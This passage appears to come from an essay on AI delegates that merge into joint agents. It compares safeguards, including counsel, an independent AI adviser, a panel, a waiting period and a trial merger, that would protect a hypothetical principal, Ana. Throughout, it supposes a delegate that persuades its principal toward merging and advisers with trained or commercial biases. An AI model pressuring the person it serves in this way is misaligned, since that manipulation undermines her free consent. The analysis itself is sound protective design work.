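Human advisers are not necessarily independent either. A lawyer might ask the same model to review the merger contract and pass on its answer, or the operator might pay the lawyer for each certificate. As mergers spread, the lawyer's own delegate may already have joined the same joint agent, which would then manage both the lawyer's and the client's affairs. Disinterested advisers could therefore become harder to find as more people need them.

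### Five safeguards compared

| Safeguard | What it adds for Ana | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human counsel | Someone who owes her professional duties and can be sued | Cost, and limited ability to assess how the joint agent will behave |
| An AI adviser barred from joining any merger | Cheap, detailed comparison of her offers | The bar removes its prospect of gain but not a trained bias |
| A court or panel | A decision-maker with power to stop the merger | Slow, and may know little about what Ana wants |
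| A waiting period | Time away from the delegate's arguments | The delegate may keep arguing, or the offer may expire |
| A trial merger | Evidence of how the joint agent treats her | She may become too dependent on it to leave |

The barred adviser costs the least, but who makes it matters as much as the bar. A company that would lose customers to the joint agent might supply an adviser that finds fault with every merger. Ana could ask for the adviser's record, including how often it recommended joining and how those mergers turned out. The adviser should also run on a different model from her delegate's.

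A human lawyer is better placed to notice that Ana is frightened or cannot explain the merger in her own words. The lawyer could start from the barred adviser's comparison, as long as the lawyer checks the important facts independently. This would cost less than having a lawyer do all the work, and someone would still be answerable for the advice.

Unlike the other safeguards, a court or panel can refuse a merger that Ana wants. This power is useful when she would obey the delegate whatever anyone told her. It is harder to justify when she has understood the offer and values something the panel does not.

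The waiting period should be long enough for the delegate's influence on the principal to fade. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's effect on political opinions had mostly faded when they checked months later, but this does not show that a week would be enough. During the wait, the delegate should answer factual questions about the merger through the adviser and otherwise not discuss it, so that it does not gain more time to persuade her.

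A trial merger lets Ana judge the joint agent from experience rather than predictions. But after three months, the joint agent may have more information about her contracts than her stored delegate does, and leaving may feel like a loss. The trial should end automatically unless she chooses to continue, and her old delegate should be kept up to date throughout. She should also see an adviser again at the end of the trial, because she will not yet have consented to a permanent merger.
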